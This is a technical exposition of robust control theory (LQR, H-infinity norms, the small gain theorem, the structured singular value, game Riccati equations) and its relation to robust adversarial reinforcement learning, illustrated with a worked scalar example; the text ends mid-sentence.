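# Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning and Robust Control Theory

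## Feedback control, reinforcement learning and zero-sum games: the basics

Robust control theory is a branch of engineering mathematics for designing feedback laws for machines whose behaviour is known only approximately. The designer specifies a class of disturbances or modelling errors and looks for the law that performs best against the worst of them. Robust adversarial reinforcement learning, a machine-learning method that Pinto and colleagues proposed under that name in 2017, has a similar aim but works by trial and error. One learner, the protagonist, controls a simulated system while a second, the adversary, disturbs it. Both approaches lead to a zero-sum game, and the game is the same when the system is linear, the costs are quadratic and the adversary is penalized for the energy it uses. Outside that case the two approaches are less alike, and comparing them requires some terms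 from each field.

### Feedback and stability

A control engineer describes a system by its state x, a list of numbers (for a robot, joint angles and velocities) that contains everything about the past that matters for the future. The input u is whatever the controller can set, such as motor torques. In a linear system that moves in discrete steps, the next state is

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t) + D w(t),

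where A, B and D are fixed matrices and w is a disturbance that the controller does not choose. For the moment w is zero.

Open-loop control sets the inputs in advance, so it cannot correct anything that goes wrong along the way. Feedback control computes the input from the measured state. The simplest feedback law is u = −K x, where the matrix K is called the gain. Substituting this law into the dynamics gives the closed loop x(t+1) = (A − BK) x(t). After t steps the state is (A − BK)ᵗ x(0), which decays to zero from every starting point exactly when all eigenvalues of A − BK have magnitude below 1. The largest of these magnitudes is the spectral radius ρ(A − BK), so the closed loop is stable exactly when ρ(A − BK) < 1. A gain that satisfies this condition is called a stabilising gain.

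A system whose state is a single number illustrates most of the main ideas. Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, use such a system, with A = 2.7 and B = −0.45. Without control, the state is multiplied by 2.7 at every step. With feedback, the factor becomes 2.7 + 0.45K, which lies between −1 and 1 when K is between about −8.22 and −3.78. These gains are negative because B is negative.

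### The linear-quadratic regulator

Any gain in that interval stabilises the system, and the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) is the standard way of choosing among them. The designer picks two positive definite matrices, Q and R, and charges xᵀQx + uᵀRu at each step: Q penalises distance from the target state, R penalises effort. The total cost of a stabilising gain K, summed over an infinite future, is x(0)ᵀ P_K x(0), where P_K solves the Lyapunov equation

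P_K = Q + KᵀRK + (A − BK)ᵀ P_K (A − BK).

In words, the cost from here on equals the cost of this step plus the cost from the next state on. Minimising over the input at each step as well turns this into the Riccati equation,

P = Q + AᵀPA − AᵀPB (R + BᵀPB)⁻¹ BᵀPA,

and the best gain is K* = (R + BᵀPB)⁻¹ BᵀPA. Under standard conditions exactly one solution P makes the closed loop stable, and ordinary linear algebra finds it.

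For the one-number system with Q = R = 1, working the two equations through by hand gives these costs from a starting state of 1:

| Gain K | Closed-loop factor | Total cost P_K |
|---|---|---|
| −3.8 | 0.99 | 776 |
| −4.6 | 0.63 | 36.7 |
| −5.20 (the LQR gain) | 0.36 | 32.2 |
| −6.6 | −0.27 | 48.1 |
| −8.2 | −0.99 | 3,429 |

The cost is fairly flat in the middle of the stabilising interval and rises to infinity at both edges. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Theoretical Foundation of Policy Optimization for Learning Control Policies*, call this property coerciveness. It makes the cost a barrier, so a search that only lowers the cost cannot leave the set of stabilising gains.

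The matrix P can also be used to prove that the state approaches the target. Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) point out in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* that, along the optimal closed loop, xᵀPx falls at every step by exactly that step's cost. A function that is positive away from the target and never increases is a Lyapunov function, and if it strictly decreases, the state must approach the target. Checking a matrix inequality is enough to establish this, without simulating any trajectories. Engineers call such a function a certificate, and robust control extends the idea to bounds that hold for every disturbance in a class.

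LQR does not prepare a controller for disturbances. Adding zero-mean random noise to the dynamics raises the lowest achievable cost by a constant but does not change the best gain. In *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning*, Recht (2018) counts this among the attractions of quadratic costs. For robustness it is closer to a drawback, because a designer who models uncertainty as this kind of noise gets the same controller as one who ignores it.

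### Reinforcement learning, with LQR as an instance

Reinforcement learning models a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability distribution for the next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. A policy is a rule, possibly random, for choosing an action in each state. A policy's value function gives the expected total future reward from each starting state.

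Most reinforcement learning work discounts future rewards, multiplying a reward t steps ahead by δᵗ, where the discount factor δ is below 1. (Reinforcement learning usually writes γ for this factor, but in control theory γ denotes a robustness level.) Discounting keeps infinite sums of bounded rewards finite and gives a simple recursion, the Bellman equation, in which the value of a state is the immediate reward plus δ times the expected value of the next state. However, a finite discounted cost does not show that a system is stable. In the one-number system, the discounted cost is finite whenever δ(2.7 + 0.45K)² < 1. With δ = 0.9, a closed-loop factor of 1.05 satisfies this condition, although the state grows without limit.

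LQR fits the definition exactly. The state is x, the action is u, the next state is Ax + Bu with certainty, the reward is minus the cost, and δ is 1. The value function of the policy u = −K x is −xᵀP_K x. The Lyapunov equation is the Bellman equation for that policy, and the Riccati equation is the Bellman equation with the best action taken at every step. Recht describes reinforcement learning as optimal control with unknown dynamics. The LQR designer knows A and B and solves for K, whereas the learner sees only trajectories and rewards.

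Policy gradient methods directly adjust the parameters θ of a stochastic policy π_θ. The learner tries actions, records what follows, and shifts θ to make actions followed by high reward more probable. The policy gradient theorem gives the direction of steepest improvement as the average of ∇log π_θ(u|x) multiplied by the action value, taken over the states and actions that the policy produces. The action value is the expected total reward after taking u in x. The formula contains no derivative of the dynamics, so a black-box simulator is enough.

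REINFORCE, the basic algorithm of this kind, is noisy because it estimates action values from raw sampled rewards. Recht observes that subtracting one million from rewards between 0 and 1 slows it down by a factor of a million, even though the best policy has not changed. Actor-critic methods reduce the noise by learning a second function, the critic, which estimates action values. These estimates guide updates to the policy, which is called the actor.

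A plain gradient step also depends on the arbitrary way in which the parameters describe the policy. The natural policy gradient corrects for this by multiplying the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly a change in θ changes the distribution of actions. For LQR all of this has a closed form, which Fazel, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods for the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, derive. With C(K) for the expected cost over random starting states, the gradient is

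∇C(K) = 2 [(R + BᵀP_K B) K − BᵀP_K A] Σ_K,

where Σ_K is the expected sum over time of x xᵀ. The natural gradient strips off the last factor:

K ← K − 2η [(R + BᵀP_K B) K − BᵀP_K A],

with step size η. Multiplying the bracket from the left by (R + BᵀP_K B)⁻¹ as well gives the Gauss-Newton method. At η = ½ this is policy iteration, which alternates between computing the value of the current policy and choosing the best action against that value. It is fast. On the one-number system, starting from K = −4.6, one step leads to −5.29 and the next to −5.204; the optimum is −5.2025.

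Convergence to the optimum is less obvious than the example suggests, because LQR problems are not always convex. Fazel and colleagues show that, with three or more state variables, there are problems in which two gains both have finite cost but their average has infinite cost. They nevertheless prove that gradient descent converges to the global optimum. The key step is an inequality called gradient dominance, which bounds the excess cost C(K) − C(K*) by a constant times the squared size of the gradient. Any gain at which the gradient is zero is therefore optimal.

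The theorem assumes a stabilising initial gain, small enough steps, and starting states that vary in every direction. It extends to gradients estimated from simulated trajectories, where the number of samples needed grows polynomially in the problem's constants. The proven rate is considerably better for the natural gradient. For systems with continuing noise, *Sample-Efficient Model-Free Policy Gradient Methods for Stochastic LQR via Robust Linear Regression* (2025) restates a result that each natural gradient step shrinks the excess cost by at least a fixed factor. These guarantees all concern a single learner.

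### Two players with opposed aims

In a zero-sum game, one player's loss is the other's gain, so a single number describes the outcome. Suppose the protagonist picks a row of the table below, the adversary picks a column, and the protagonist pays the adversary the amount in that cell.

| | Adversary: heads | Adversary: tails |
|---|---|---|
| Protagonist: heads | −1 | +1 |
| Protagonist: tails | +1 | −1 |

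This is the game of matching pennies. A player's best response is the choice that serves it best against a fixed choice by the opponent. Here the protagonist's best response is to match and the adversary's is to mismatch. If the protagonist commits first, the adversary mismatches and the protagonist loses 1. This is the min-max value, because the protagonist minimises its worst-case loss. If the adversary commits first, the protagonist matches and its loss is −1, which is the max-min value. In any zero-sum game the max-min value is at most the min-max value, because a player can do no worse by knowing the opponent's choice in advance.

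A saddle point is a pair of choices that are best responses to each other. For a protagonist who lowers a cost C through K and an adversary who raises it through L, the condition reads

C(K*, L) ≤ C(K*, L*) ≤ C(K, L*) for every K and L.

When a game has a saddle point, min-max equals max-min, so it does not matter which player commits first. None of the four cells in matching pennies is a saddle point, and players who take turns playing best responses cycle through the cells forever. If both players may randomise, there is a saddle point where each tosses a fair coin, and the expected payment is 0. Some games have a saddle point without randomising. For example, if the bottom row of matching pennies is changed to two zeros, tails against tails becomes a saddle point, because the adversary gains nothing by switching and the protagonist would pay 1 for switching.

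Robust design is a min-max problem because the designer fixes the feedback law before the disturbance arrives. Zhang and colleagues note that, under standard assumptions, the linear-quadratic game behind H-infinity control has a saddle point in which the protagonist plays u = −K* x and the adversary plays w = −L* x. Both gains are fixed, so neither player needs to randomize.

### The gap between the model and the machine

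Every calculation above assumed that A and B were correct. If the true A is 2.72 instead of 2.7, an error of less than one per cent, the gain of −3.8 that stabilises the model gives a closed-loop factor of 1.01, and the state diverges. The LQR gain of −5.20 still stabilises the system for any A up to about 3.34, but optimality does not guarantee such a margin in general. Vernade and colleagues remark that the control literature contains many designs that are optimal in theory but lack robust stability.

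Simulators have the same weakness on a larger scale. In *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) distinguish the reality gap, the difference between the simulated and real environments, from the performance gap, the difference in the return that one policy earns in each. The causes they list include treating flexible links as rigid and reducing contact between surfaces to points with simplified friction. Simulators also rarely model the battery, so a policy that relies on full torque gets less torque on the real robot when the voltage sags.

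Training can make matters worse, because an optimiser searching for high reward will also find reward that exists only due to simulator errors. The transferred policy has to perform well in the real world. Aljalbout and colleagues state the aim of transfer as a minimal performance gap, which is too weak if taken literally, since a policy that fails equally badly in simulation and in reality also satisfies it.

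Control theory addresses the problem by specifying which errors the model may contain and proving that one feedback law works for all of them. The proofs use measures such as the H-infinity norm, the largest factor by which a stable linear system can amplify the size of an input signal, where size is the square root of the signal's energy. In reinforcement learning, the usual approach is to vary the simulator, mostly through domain randomisation, which draws masses, frictions and similar parameters at random during training. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) calls this the dominant remedy. *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (2026) also lists the adversarial method, which trains a second learner to choose the disturbances.

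## How a modelling error becomes a disturbance

The LQR feeds back the whole state, but the sensors on most machines measure only part of it, and with noise. The usual remedy in the 1970s was the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) regulator. It estimates the state with a Kalman filter, the best estimator for a known linear model with Gaussian noise, and applies the LQR gain to the estimate. The LQG regulator is optimal if the model is right, but it was unclear how wrong the model could be before the loop became unstable. Robust control grew out of this gap in optimal control.

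In continuous time, with one input and the full state measured, an LQR loop stays stable if the actuator delivers more than half the intended force, with no upper limit. The tolerated range is narrower in discrete time. In the scalar system with A = 2.7 and B = −0.45, the LQR gain tolerates an actuator between 0.73 and 1.58 times its assumed strength.

### Doyle's counterexample

Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, settled the question for LQG in a two-page note whose entire abstract reads "There are none." His counterexample has two states, one input and one measurement:

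dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + n,  dx₂/dt = x₂ + u + n,  y = x₁ + v,

where n and v are white noise. The running cost is q(x₁ + x₂)² + u², and σ is the intensity of n. The optimal controller multiplies the sum of the two estimated states by −f, with f = 2 + √(4 + q). The Kalman filter corrects each estimate by d = 2 + √(4 + σ) times the error in the predicted measurement.

Now suppose the actuator delivers m times the force in the model. Stability requires both

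1 + (1 − m) d f > 0 and d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1) d f > 0.

With q = σ = 60, d and f both equal 10, and the loop becomes unstable if the actuator is more than 1 per cent too strong or more than 8 per cent too weak. With q = σ = 9,996, an actuator that is too strong by one part in ten thousand makes the loop unstable. The margins shrink as the design puts less relative weight on control effort and assumes stronger noise. Doyle remarked that engineers had often treated these two adjustments as informal ways to make a design less sensitive.

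The noise in the LQG model is independent of the controller's actions. A miscalibrated actuator that applies m times the commanded input u adds the signal (m − 1)u. This signal depends on the controller's output and returns to the controller through the plant, so no amount of independent noise can represent it.

In *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Venkataraman and Seiler (2018) posed LQG as a reinforcement learning task and showed on a simple example that learning from partial observations can also lead to poor margins. They proposed applying random perturbations at the plant's input during training. The size of the perturbations sets the trade-off between performance and robustness. Doyle had ended his note with a related suggestion, to add fictitious noise when designing the filter.

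### The loop of plant, controller and error

Suppose the true state matrix is A + E, while the designer knows only A. The true system moves according to

x(t+1) = (A + E) x(t) + B u(t) = A x(t) + B u(t) + w(t), with w(t) = E x(t).

This is the designer's model with an extra input (here D is the identity matrix). The rewriting is exact, and it works for other errors too. If B is wrong by F, the extra input is F u. If the model omits a motor's lag, the extra input depends on past values of u as well.

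In general there are three boxes. The plant receives the control u and the disturbance w, and produces the state x and an output z, which collects whatever signals the error depends on. The controller maps x to u. The third box, Δ, contains everything the model leaves out and maps z to w. Since the designer knows the plant and the controller, they can merge them into a single known system M that maps w to z. M and Δ then form a loop in which each one's output is the other's input.

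The designer does not know Δ but can bound its size, often with a weight that varies with frequency, because models tend to be less accurate for fast motions than for slow ones. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Morimoto and Doya brought this approach into reinforcement learning and pointed out that a disturbance due to modelling error can be strongly correlated, so the standard Gaussian assumption may fail. The theory therefore needs a measure of amplification that holds for every signal.

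### The H-infinity norm

That measure is the H-infinity norm. In the time domain, for a stable system M that starts from rest,

‖M‖∞ = the largest possible value of ‖z‖₂ / ‖w‖₂, where ‖w‖₂ = √(Σₜ |w(t)|²).

We can also compute this number in the frequency domain. If the input is a sinusoid of frequency ω, the output settles to a sinusoid of the same frequency once the transient has died away. The transfer function M(e^{iω}) determines the change in amplitude and phase. With z = Cx, this function is C(e^{iω}I − A + BK)⁻¹D. For a single input and output, the norm is the peak of |M(e^{iω})| over all frequencies. For several channels, the amplification also depends on how the input is spread over them, so we replace the absolute value with the largest singular value, which is the greatest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector.

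The two definitions agree because a signal's energy is the sum of the energies at its separate frequencies. No signal's gain can exceed the peak, and a long enough burst of the worst sinusoid comes arbitrarily close to it.

For the one-number system with K = −4.6, the closed-loop factor is 0.63 and the transfer function from w to x is 1/(e^{iω} − 0.63). Its magnitude peaks at 1/0.37 ≈ 2.70 when ω = 0, so a constant disturbance of 1 eventually holds the state at 2.70. A disturbance of the same size that changes sign at every step moves the state by only 0.61.

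### The small gain theorem

The theorem that connects the norm to Δ goes back to *On the input-output stability of time-varying nonlinear feedback systems Part one* (Zames, 1966), which does not assume linearity at the outset. In the notation used here, if M is stable and ‖M‖∞ ≤ γ, then the loop is stable for every stable Δ with ‖Δ‖∞ < 1/γ. Halving γ, the attenuation level, doubles the size of modelling error for which stability is guaranteed.

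The proof is short. Let an outside signal s enter the loop, so that w = Δz + s and z = Mw. Then

‖w‖ ≤ ‖Δ‖ ‖M‖ ‖w‖ + ‖s‖, and therefore ‖w‖ ≤ ‖s‖ / (1 − ‖Δ‖ ‖M‖).

If the product of the two gains is below 1, a finite s produces a finite w. Strictly, this argument assumes that ‖w‖ is finite, which is what it needs to prove. Truncating all signals at some time T fixes this, because the truncated signals have finite norm and the bound does not depend on T. Lecture notes by Peet present the argument as a geometric series: if ‖Q‖ < 1, then (I − Q)⁻¹ = I + Q + Q² + …. With Q = ΔM, each successive term represents one more trip around the loop, and each trip shrinks the signal.

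Conversely, if ‖M‖∞ > γ, some stable linear Δ with gain below 1/γ destabilises the loop. NASA's workshop lecture *Robust Stability With Unstructured Uncertainty* (2025) proves this by constructing such a Δ. At a frequency ω₀ where |M| exceeds γ, Δ has gain 1/|M| and a phase chosen so that a sinusoid returns unchanged after one trip around the loop and therefore sustains itself forever. A constant gain with a delay is enough. So 1/‖M‖∞ is the exact margin for linear time-invariant errors when the designer knows only their size. *The Necessity of the Small-Gain Theorem for Time-Varying and Nonlinear Systems* extends the result, with a modified notion of gain, to nonlinear plants with nonlinear time-varying errors.

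The NASA lecture also gives a design example that shows why the norm is worth computing. The plant is 5/(s + 2), and its relative error is 10 per cent at low frequencies and grows at frequencies above 2 radians per second. A slow controller, with a bandwidth of 6 radians per second, gives a weighted norm of 0.3, so the loop stays stable for errors up to 3.3 times as large as the specification. A faster controller, with a bandwidth of 30 radians per second, has a phase margin of 76 degrees, which is comfortable by the classical test. But its weighted norm is 1.4, and the construction above yields an error of size 0.70, well inside the specification, that makes the loop oscillate.

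### Four gains for one plant

In the one-number system, we can compare the bound with the true stability limits. Let the real A be 2.7 + e for some constant e. The error enters as w = e x, so the size of Δ is |e|. With K = −4.6, the theorem guarantees stability for |e| < 1/2.70 = 0.37. The true closed-loop factor is 0.63 + e, which reaches 1 at e = 0.37, so the guarantee is exact for positive e. For negative e, the loop remains stable until e reaches −1.63.

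| Gain K | Closed-loop factor | ‖M‖∞ from w to x | Errors the theorem allows | Constant errors that are harmless | Cost without error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4.6 | 0.63 | 2.70 | ±0.37 | −1.63 to 0.37 | 36.7 |
| −5.20 (LQR) | 0.36 | 1.56 | ±0.64 | −1.36 to 0.64 | 32.2 |
| −6 | 0 | 1 | ±1 | −1 to 1 | 37.0 |
| −6.6 | −0.27 | 1.37 | ±0.73 | −0.73 to 1.27 | 48.1 |

Changing the gain from the LQR value to −6 raises the nominal cost by about 15 per cent and the guaranteed margin by more than half. Going further, to −6.6, raises the cost again but reduces the margin.

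At K = −6.6 the theorem allows errors only up to 0.73, although a constant positive error becomes harmful only at 1.27. The theorem's limit is lower because it also covers errors that are not constant. If an error of +0.8 acts at once, the closed-loop factor is −0.27 + 0.8 = 0.53, and the loop is very stable. If the same error acts one step late, so that w(t) = 0.8 x(t−1), the state satisfies x(t+1) = −0.27 x(t) + 0.8 x(t−1) and grows by about 4 per cent a step, alternating in sign. A designer who knows only that the error has size 0.8 must therefore plan for the delayed case.

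### Structured uncertainty and μ

Control engineers call a guarantee conservative when it rules out harmless errors or protects against errors that cannot occur. LibreTexts' *Stability Robustness Analysis* gives two typical reasons for this. The designer may know something about the error's phase, as in the example of the constant e. Or several separate errors may enter at different points, so that the matrix Δ combining them has blocks on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The small gain theorem does not use either the phase or the positions of the zeros.

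The second case arises even with one state, if both A and B are uncertain. With errors e in A and b in B, and K = −6, the true closed-loop factor is e + 6b. If each error may be as large as ε, the loop is stable for all such errors exactly when 7ε < 1, or ε < 0.143. To apply the theorem, we split the disturbance into w₁ = e x and w₂ = b u, so that Δ is the diagonal matrix with entries e and b. Apart from a phase factor, M is then the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (6, 6) at every frequency. Its largest singular value is √74 ≈ 8.60, so the theorem guarantees stability only for ε < 0.116. This bound is smaller because it also covers full matrices Δ, in which x also drives w₂ and u also drives w₁.

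The gap can be far wider. *Structured Uncertainties* (Recht, 2026) gives a system matrix with eigenvalues of ½ and a largest singular value of about 250. The loop tolerates an error of size 2 if the error multiplies all channels by the same number, but only 0.004 if the error can mix channels arbitrarily.

The structured singular value μ measures the margin for whatever structure the designer can justify. Packard and Doyle (1993), in *The Complex Structured Singular Value*, define it for a matrix M as

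μ(M) = 1 / min { σ̄(Δ) : Δ has the given structure and det(I − MΔ) = 0 },

where σ̄ is the largest singular value, and μ(M) = 0 if no such Δ exists. The determinant vanishes exactly when a nonzero signal can circulate in the loop with no input, so 1/μ is the size of the smallest permitted error that destabilises it. For a dynamic system the designer computes μ at each frequency, and the margin is 1 over the peak. In the example with two errors, μ = 7, which recovers the true limit of 1/7.

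For any structure, μ(M) is at least the spectral radius ρ(M) and at most the largest singular value σ̄(M). It equals ρ(M) if Δ is a single number times the identity, and σ̄(M) if Δ is a full matrix. Rescaling the channels by a matrix D that commutes with every permitted Δ does not change μ but can change the largest singular value, so minimizing σ̄(DMD⁻¹) over all such D gives a tighter upper bound. In the example, the best D lowers the upper bound from 8.60 to exactly 7.

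The scaled bound is usually higher than μ. Helmersson, in *Robust Multivariable Control*, puts the typical gap at 15 per cent, an error on the safe side. When the errors are real numbers, such as an unknown mass, μ may be infeasible to compute exactly. Fu proves in *The Real Structured Singular Value is Hardly Approximable* that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an upper bound within even an exponentially large factor of the true value. But Keivan, Havens and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Free μ Synthesis via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, note that the bound with a constant D is exact if the structured errors may vary arbitrarily in time. They then use adversarial training to search for controllers that minimise this bound.

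### Forces with a ceiling and forces that grow

In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) base their method on the same rewriting: "modeling errors can be viewed as extra forces/disturbances in the system". They give the example of high friction, which resembles extra forces at the contact points against the direction of motion. They hypothesize that a policy robust to all disturbances will also be robust to differences between training and test conditions. However, the adversary they train cannot apply all disturbances, because its force is limited to a maximum, the parameter that sets how hard the training is.

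As algebra the claim is sound, since w = e x reproduces the true system at every step. The ceiling on the force is where it weakens. Take K = −4.6 again and let an adversary apply any force of size at most 1. The state obeys

|x(t)| ≤ 0.63ᵗ |x(0)| + 1/(1 − 0.63),

so in the long run it cannot exceed 2.70. The same argument, with other constants, works for every stable linear loop. However clever the adversary, a bounded force cannot make such a loop diverge.

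An error of e = 0.4 raises the closed-loop factor to 0.63 + 0.4 = 1.03, so the state grows by 3 per cent a step without end. The error acts as a force of 0.4x, which grows with the state. Starting from x = 1, this force reaches the adversary's limit of 1 after about 31 steps. The adversary could imitate the error exactly only until then.

Bounded forces can nevertheless yield a guarantee about modelling errors if one also records how far the state moves. Suppose that forces of size at most 1 never take the state beyond some distance r. Now replace the adversary with an error e for which |e| r ≤ 1. While the state is within r, the error's force is at most 1, and while the force is at most 1, the state stays within r. By induction the trajectory never leaves. For K = −4.6, r is 2.70, and the condition |e| ≤ 0.37 gives the small gain threshold again. (This argument compares peak sizes where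 the H-infinity norm compares energies. In the one-number system the two gains coincide, but in general they differ.)

The relevant measure is therefore the worst excursion per unit of force. The loop with K = −3.8 stays bounded under every bounded force, yet an error of less than one per cent in A destabilises it, so boundedness alone does not show robustness. A unit force can push that loop's state as far as 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so a protagonist penalised for large states has a reason to avoid such a gain. Training against bounded forces thus encourages robustness, but the reward achieved is not a robustness margin, because a margin requires the true worst case over forces, which a learned adversary may not find.

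A limit on force suits some disturbances well. Gusts and shoves have limited strength, and so does dry friction, which depends on the load and hardly at all on speed. Pinto and colleagues' friction example is therefore a fair one. In nonlinear machines, a single bounded shove can also cause a failure that the linear calculation misses, such as tipping a walking robot too far for its motors to recover its balance. An adversary with limited force can find that failure, and the protagonist can learn to avoid it.

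Errors in mass, stiffness or actuator strength fit less well because they produce forces proportional to acceleration, displacement or command, and training covers them only where those forces stay below the ceiling. It also matters where the forces act. Pinto and colleagues' adversary for the one-legged Hopper pushes on the foot, but a miscalibrated motor acts at a joint, and a push on the foot may not reproduce its effect. In the linear model, the adversary can reproduce the disturbance E x only if it lies in the range of D. Pinto and colleagues mention that an adversary in a simulator could also change friction or mass directly, which would bring such errors into training without translating them into forces.

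The earlier method of Morimoto and Doya does not cap the disturbance w. It penalizes the adversary by γ² times the energy of w, so the force can grow in proportion to the state, as the force from a modelling error does. The resulting zero-sum game is the one that H-infinity control solves.

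## H-infinity control as a zero-sum game

A designer who wants protection against modelling errors of a given size needs a closed loop that amplifies disturbances by at most some factor γ. Let the output z collect the two things that LQR charges for, so that |z|² = xᵀQx + uᵀRu u. (Ru is the matrix R of the LQR cost, renamed because the adversary is about to get a weight of its own.) The demand on the controller is then

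Σ |z(t)|² ≤ γ² Σ |w(t)|² for every disturbance w of finite energy, starting from x(0) = 0.

### From an energy ratio to a game

Dynamic programming works on sums over time, not on ratios of sums. Moving the disturbance term to the left turns the demand into a statement about one sum:

J = Σ [xᵀQx + uᵀRu u − γ²|w|²] ≤ 0 for every w.

The controller meets the requirement exactly when the largest J that any disturbance can produce is at most 0. The designer therefore looks for the controller that minimises the largest J, which makes the problem a zero-sum game against an adversary who chooses the disturbance. The adversary may use any disturbance, but each unit of its energy subtracts γ² from J. Başar and Bernhard build their book *H∞-Optimal Control and Related Minimax Design Problems* on this soft-constrained game. Zhang and colleagues write the penalty as wᵀRw w, which allows different penalties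 for different disturbance channels. Setting Rw = γ²I gives every channel the same penalty, γ².

For a linear controller that starts from rest, the largest J is either 0 or infinite. The disturbance w = 0 gives J = 0. Doubling w doubles every state and input and so quadruples J, so if any disturbance makes J positive, scaling it up raises J without limit. The critical attenuation level γ* is the value of γ above which some controller keeps the largest J at 0 and below which none does. Bernhard (2015), in *Linear Quadratic Zero-Sum Two-Person Differential Games*, remarks that the tractable problem is deciding whether such a controller exists at a given γ, not minimising the norm directly. Finding γ* then requires a search over γ.

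The H-infinity norm also arises when the disturbance's total energy is limited. Hu and colleagues note that the squared norm is the largest quadratic cost that a disturbance of total energy 1 can cause from a zero initial state. Pinto and colleagues instead limit the adversary's force at each step, so this equivalence does not apply to their adversary.

### Completing the square

Suppose that, with best play on both sides, the cost from state x onward is V(x) = xᵀPx. The Bellman equation of the game is

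xᵀPx = min over u, max over w of [xᵀQx + uᵀRu u − wᵀRw w + (Ax + Bu + Dw)ᵀP(Ax + Bu + Dw)].

Write ξ = Ax + Bu for the next state without a disturbance, and S = Rw − DᵀPD. The terms that contain w or ξ are −wᵀSw + 2wᵀDᵀPξ + ξᵀPξ. If S is positive definite, completing the square turns them into

−(w − w°)ᵀS(w − w°) + ξᵀP̃ξ, with w° = S⁻¹DᵀPξ and P̃ = P + PD S⁻¹DᵀP.

The adversary does best with w = w°, which leaves ξᵀP̃ξ. What remains for the protagonist is an LQR step with P̃ in place of P, and its solution is the game Riccati equation

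P = Q + AᵀP̃A − AᵀP̃B (Ru + BᵀP̃B)⁻¹ BᵀP̃A.

The two gains, for u = −K*x and w = −L*x, are

K* = (Ru + BᵀP̃B)⁻¹BᵀP̃A and L* = −S⁻¹DᵀP(A − BK*).

P̃ is at least as large as P, so the protagonist acts like an LQR designer who assigns the next state a higher cost than it would have without a disturbance. As the disturbance penalty Rw grows, P̃ approaches P and the equations become those of LQR.

Completing the square in u as well gives an identity that holds for every u and every w, whether or not either player plays well:

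|z|² − wᵀRw w + V(x(t+1)) − V(x(t)) = (u + K*x)ᵀH(u + K*x) − (w − w°)ᵀS(w − w°), with H = Ru + BᵀP̃B.

If the protagonist plays u = −K*x, the first term on the right is zero and the second can only lower the total. Summing over any number of steps gives

Σ|z|² ≤ Σ wᵀRw w + x(0)ᵀPx(0).

When x(0) = 0, this is the original requirement. The argument holds for any disturbance w, including one that is a nonlinear function of the state, depends on the whole past, or comes from an adversary who knows the future. The worst disturbance maximises a quadratic expression, so it is still linear in the state. Searching over matrices L is therefore enough to find the worst case, and if the search reaches the true maximum, the resulting bound also covers nonlinear adversaries.

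### The price of a push and its return

The derivation needed S = Rw − DᵀPD to be positive definite. A push w incurs an immediate penalty of wᵀRw w for the adversary. It also shifts the next state by Dw, and a state of that size adds wᵀDᵀPDw to later costs. If S is positive definite, the penalty exceeds this gain for every nonzero push, so the adversary limits the size of its push. If the gain exceeds the penalty in some direction, the difference grows with the square of the push and the game has no finite value. *Optimal Control and Dissipativity of Linear Hermitian Matrix-Valued Dynamical Systems* (2026) derives a corresponding condition for systems whose state is a matrix and likewise interprets it as a norm bound, with γ² as the limit.

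The one-number system gives the numbers. It has A = 2.7, B = −0.45 and D = −0.15, with Q = Ru = 1 and Rw = 2.0736, which corresponds to γ = 1.44. With a single state variable, the game Riccati equation reduces to

P = 1 + 7.29P / (1 + (0.2025 − 0.0225/Rw)P).

The equation's positive root is P = 33.97. A unit disturbance lowers the adversary's objective by 2.07 through the penalty and raises it by 0.0225 × 33.97 = 0.76 through its effect on the next state, so S = 2.07 − 0.76 = 1.31. Then P̃ = 53.8, and the formulas give K* = −5.4957 and L* = 0.8834, which is the saddle point that Zhang and colleagues publish for this plant.

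Lowering the disturbance penalty Rw raises P until S reaches zero, at Rw = 0.0225P. Substituting this into the equation gives 0.2025P = 7.4925, so P = 37 and the critical value of Rw is 0.8325. Its square root is γ* = 0.912, which is 0.634 times the original γ of 1.44. As Rw falls towards its critical value, P̃ grows without bound and K* approaches A/B = −6, the gain that brings an undisturbed state to zero in one step.

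A designer cannot detect the limit from P alone, because P is only 37 there. Just below the limit, at Rw = 0.8, the equation still has a positive root, P = 37.2, but a unit push now returns 0.838, more than its penalty. A designer who solves the equation without checking S gets the gain −6.04 and may believe that it achieves the requested level of √0.8 = 0.894, when its actual level is 0.934.

When the adversary's penalty is 0.80 per unit of energy, no controller can limit its winnings, whether the controller is linear, nonlinear or has memory. If cost accrues for five more steps after the adversary's push, the adversary still gets a return of 0.83 per unit of energy against the controller's best response. This exceeds the penalty, so the adversary can win any amount with one large enough push.

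In continuous time over a finite horizon, the failure instead appears in a Riccati differential equation, which the designer solves backwards from the final time. The solution may diverge to infinity before reaching the initial time, at what is called a conjugate point. Bernhard shows that a solution over the whole interval is sufficient but not necessary for a saddle point in feedback strategies. In exceptional cases, the feedback gain diverges at an isolated moment, but the control along the actual trajectory stays finite and the saddle point still exists.

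### The bounded real lemma

The same calculation works for a gain K that someone else has chosen. Without the minimisation over u, the worst-case cost satisfies

P = Q + KᵀRuK + (A − BK)ᵀP̃(A − BK).

Let T(K) be the closed loop from the scaled disturbance Rw^½ w to the output z. By the bounded real lemma, a stabilising K gives ‖T(K)‖∞ < 1 exactly when this equation has a solution P ≥ 0 for which Rw − DᵀPD is positive definite and the loop remains stable under the adversary's best response. K is then a robustly stabilising gain. The lemma replaces a search over all frequencies, or over all disturbances, with a condition on one matrix.

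Another form of the lemma replaces the equation with an inequality. The norm is below 1 exactly when some positive definite P makes this block matrix negative definite:

| | State block | Disturbance block |
|---|---|---|
| State block | Q + KᵀRuK + (A − BK)ᵀP(A − BK) − P | (A − BK)ᵀPD |
| Disturbance block | DᵀP(A − BK) | DᵀPD − Rw |

Multiplying from both sides by the stacked vector (x, w) shows why. For every nonzero pair of state and disturbance, the inequality says that

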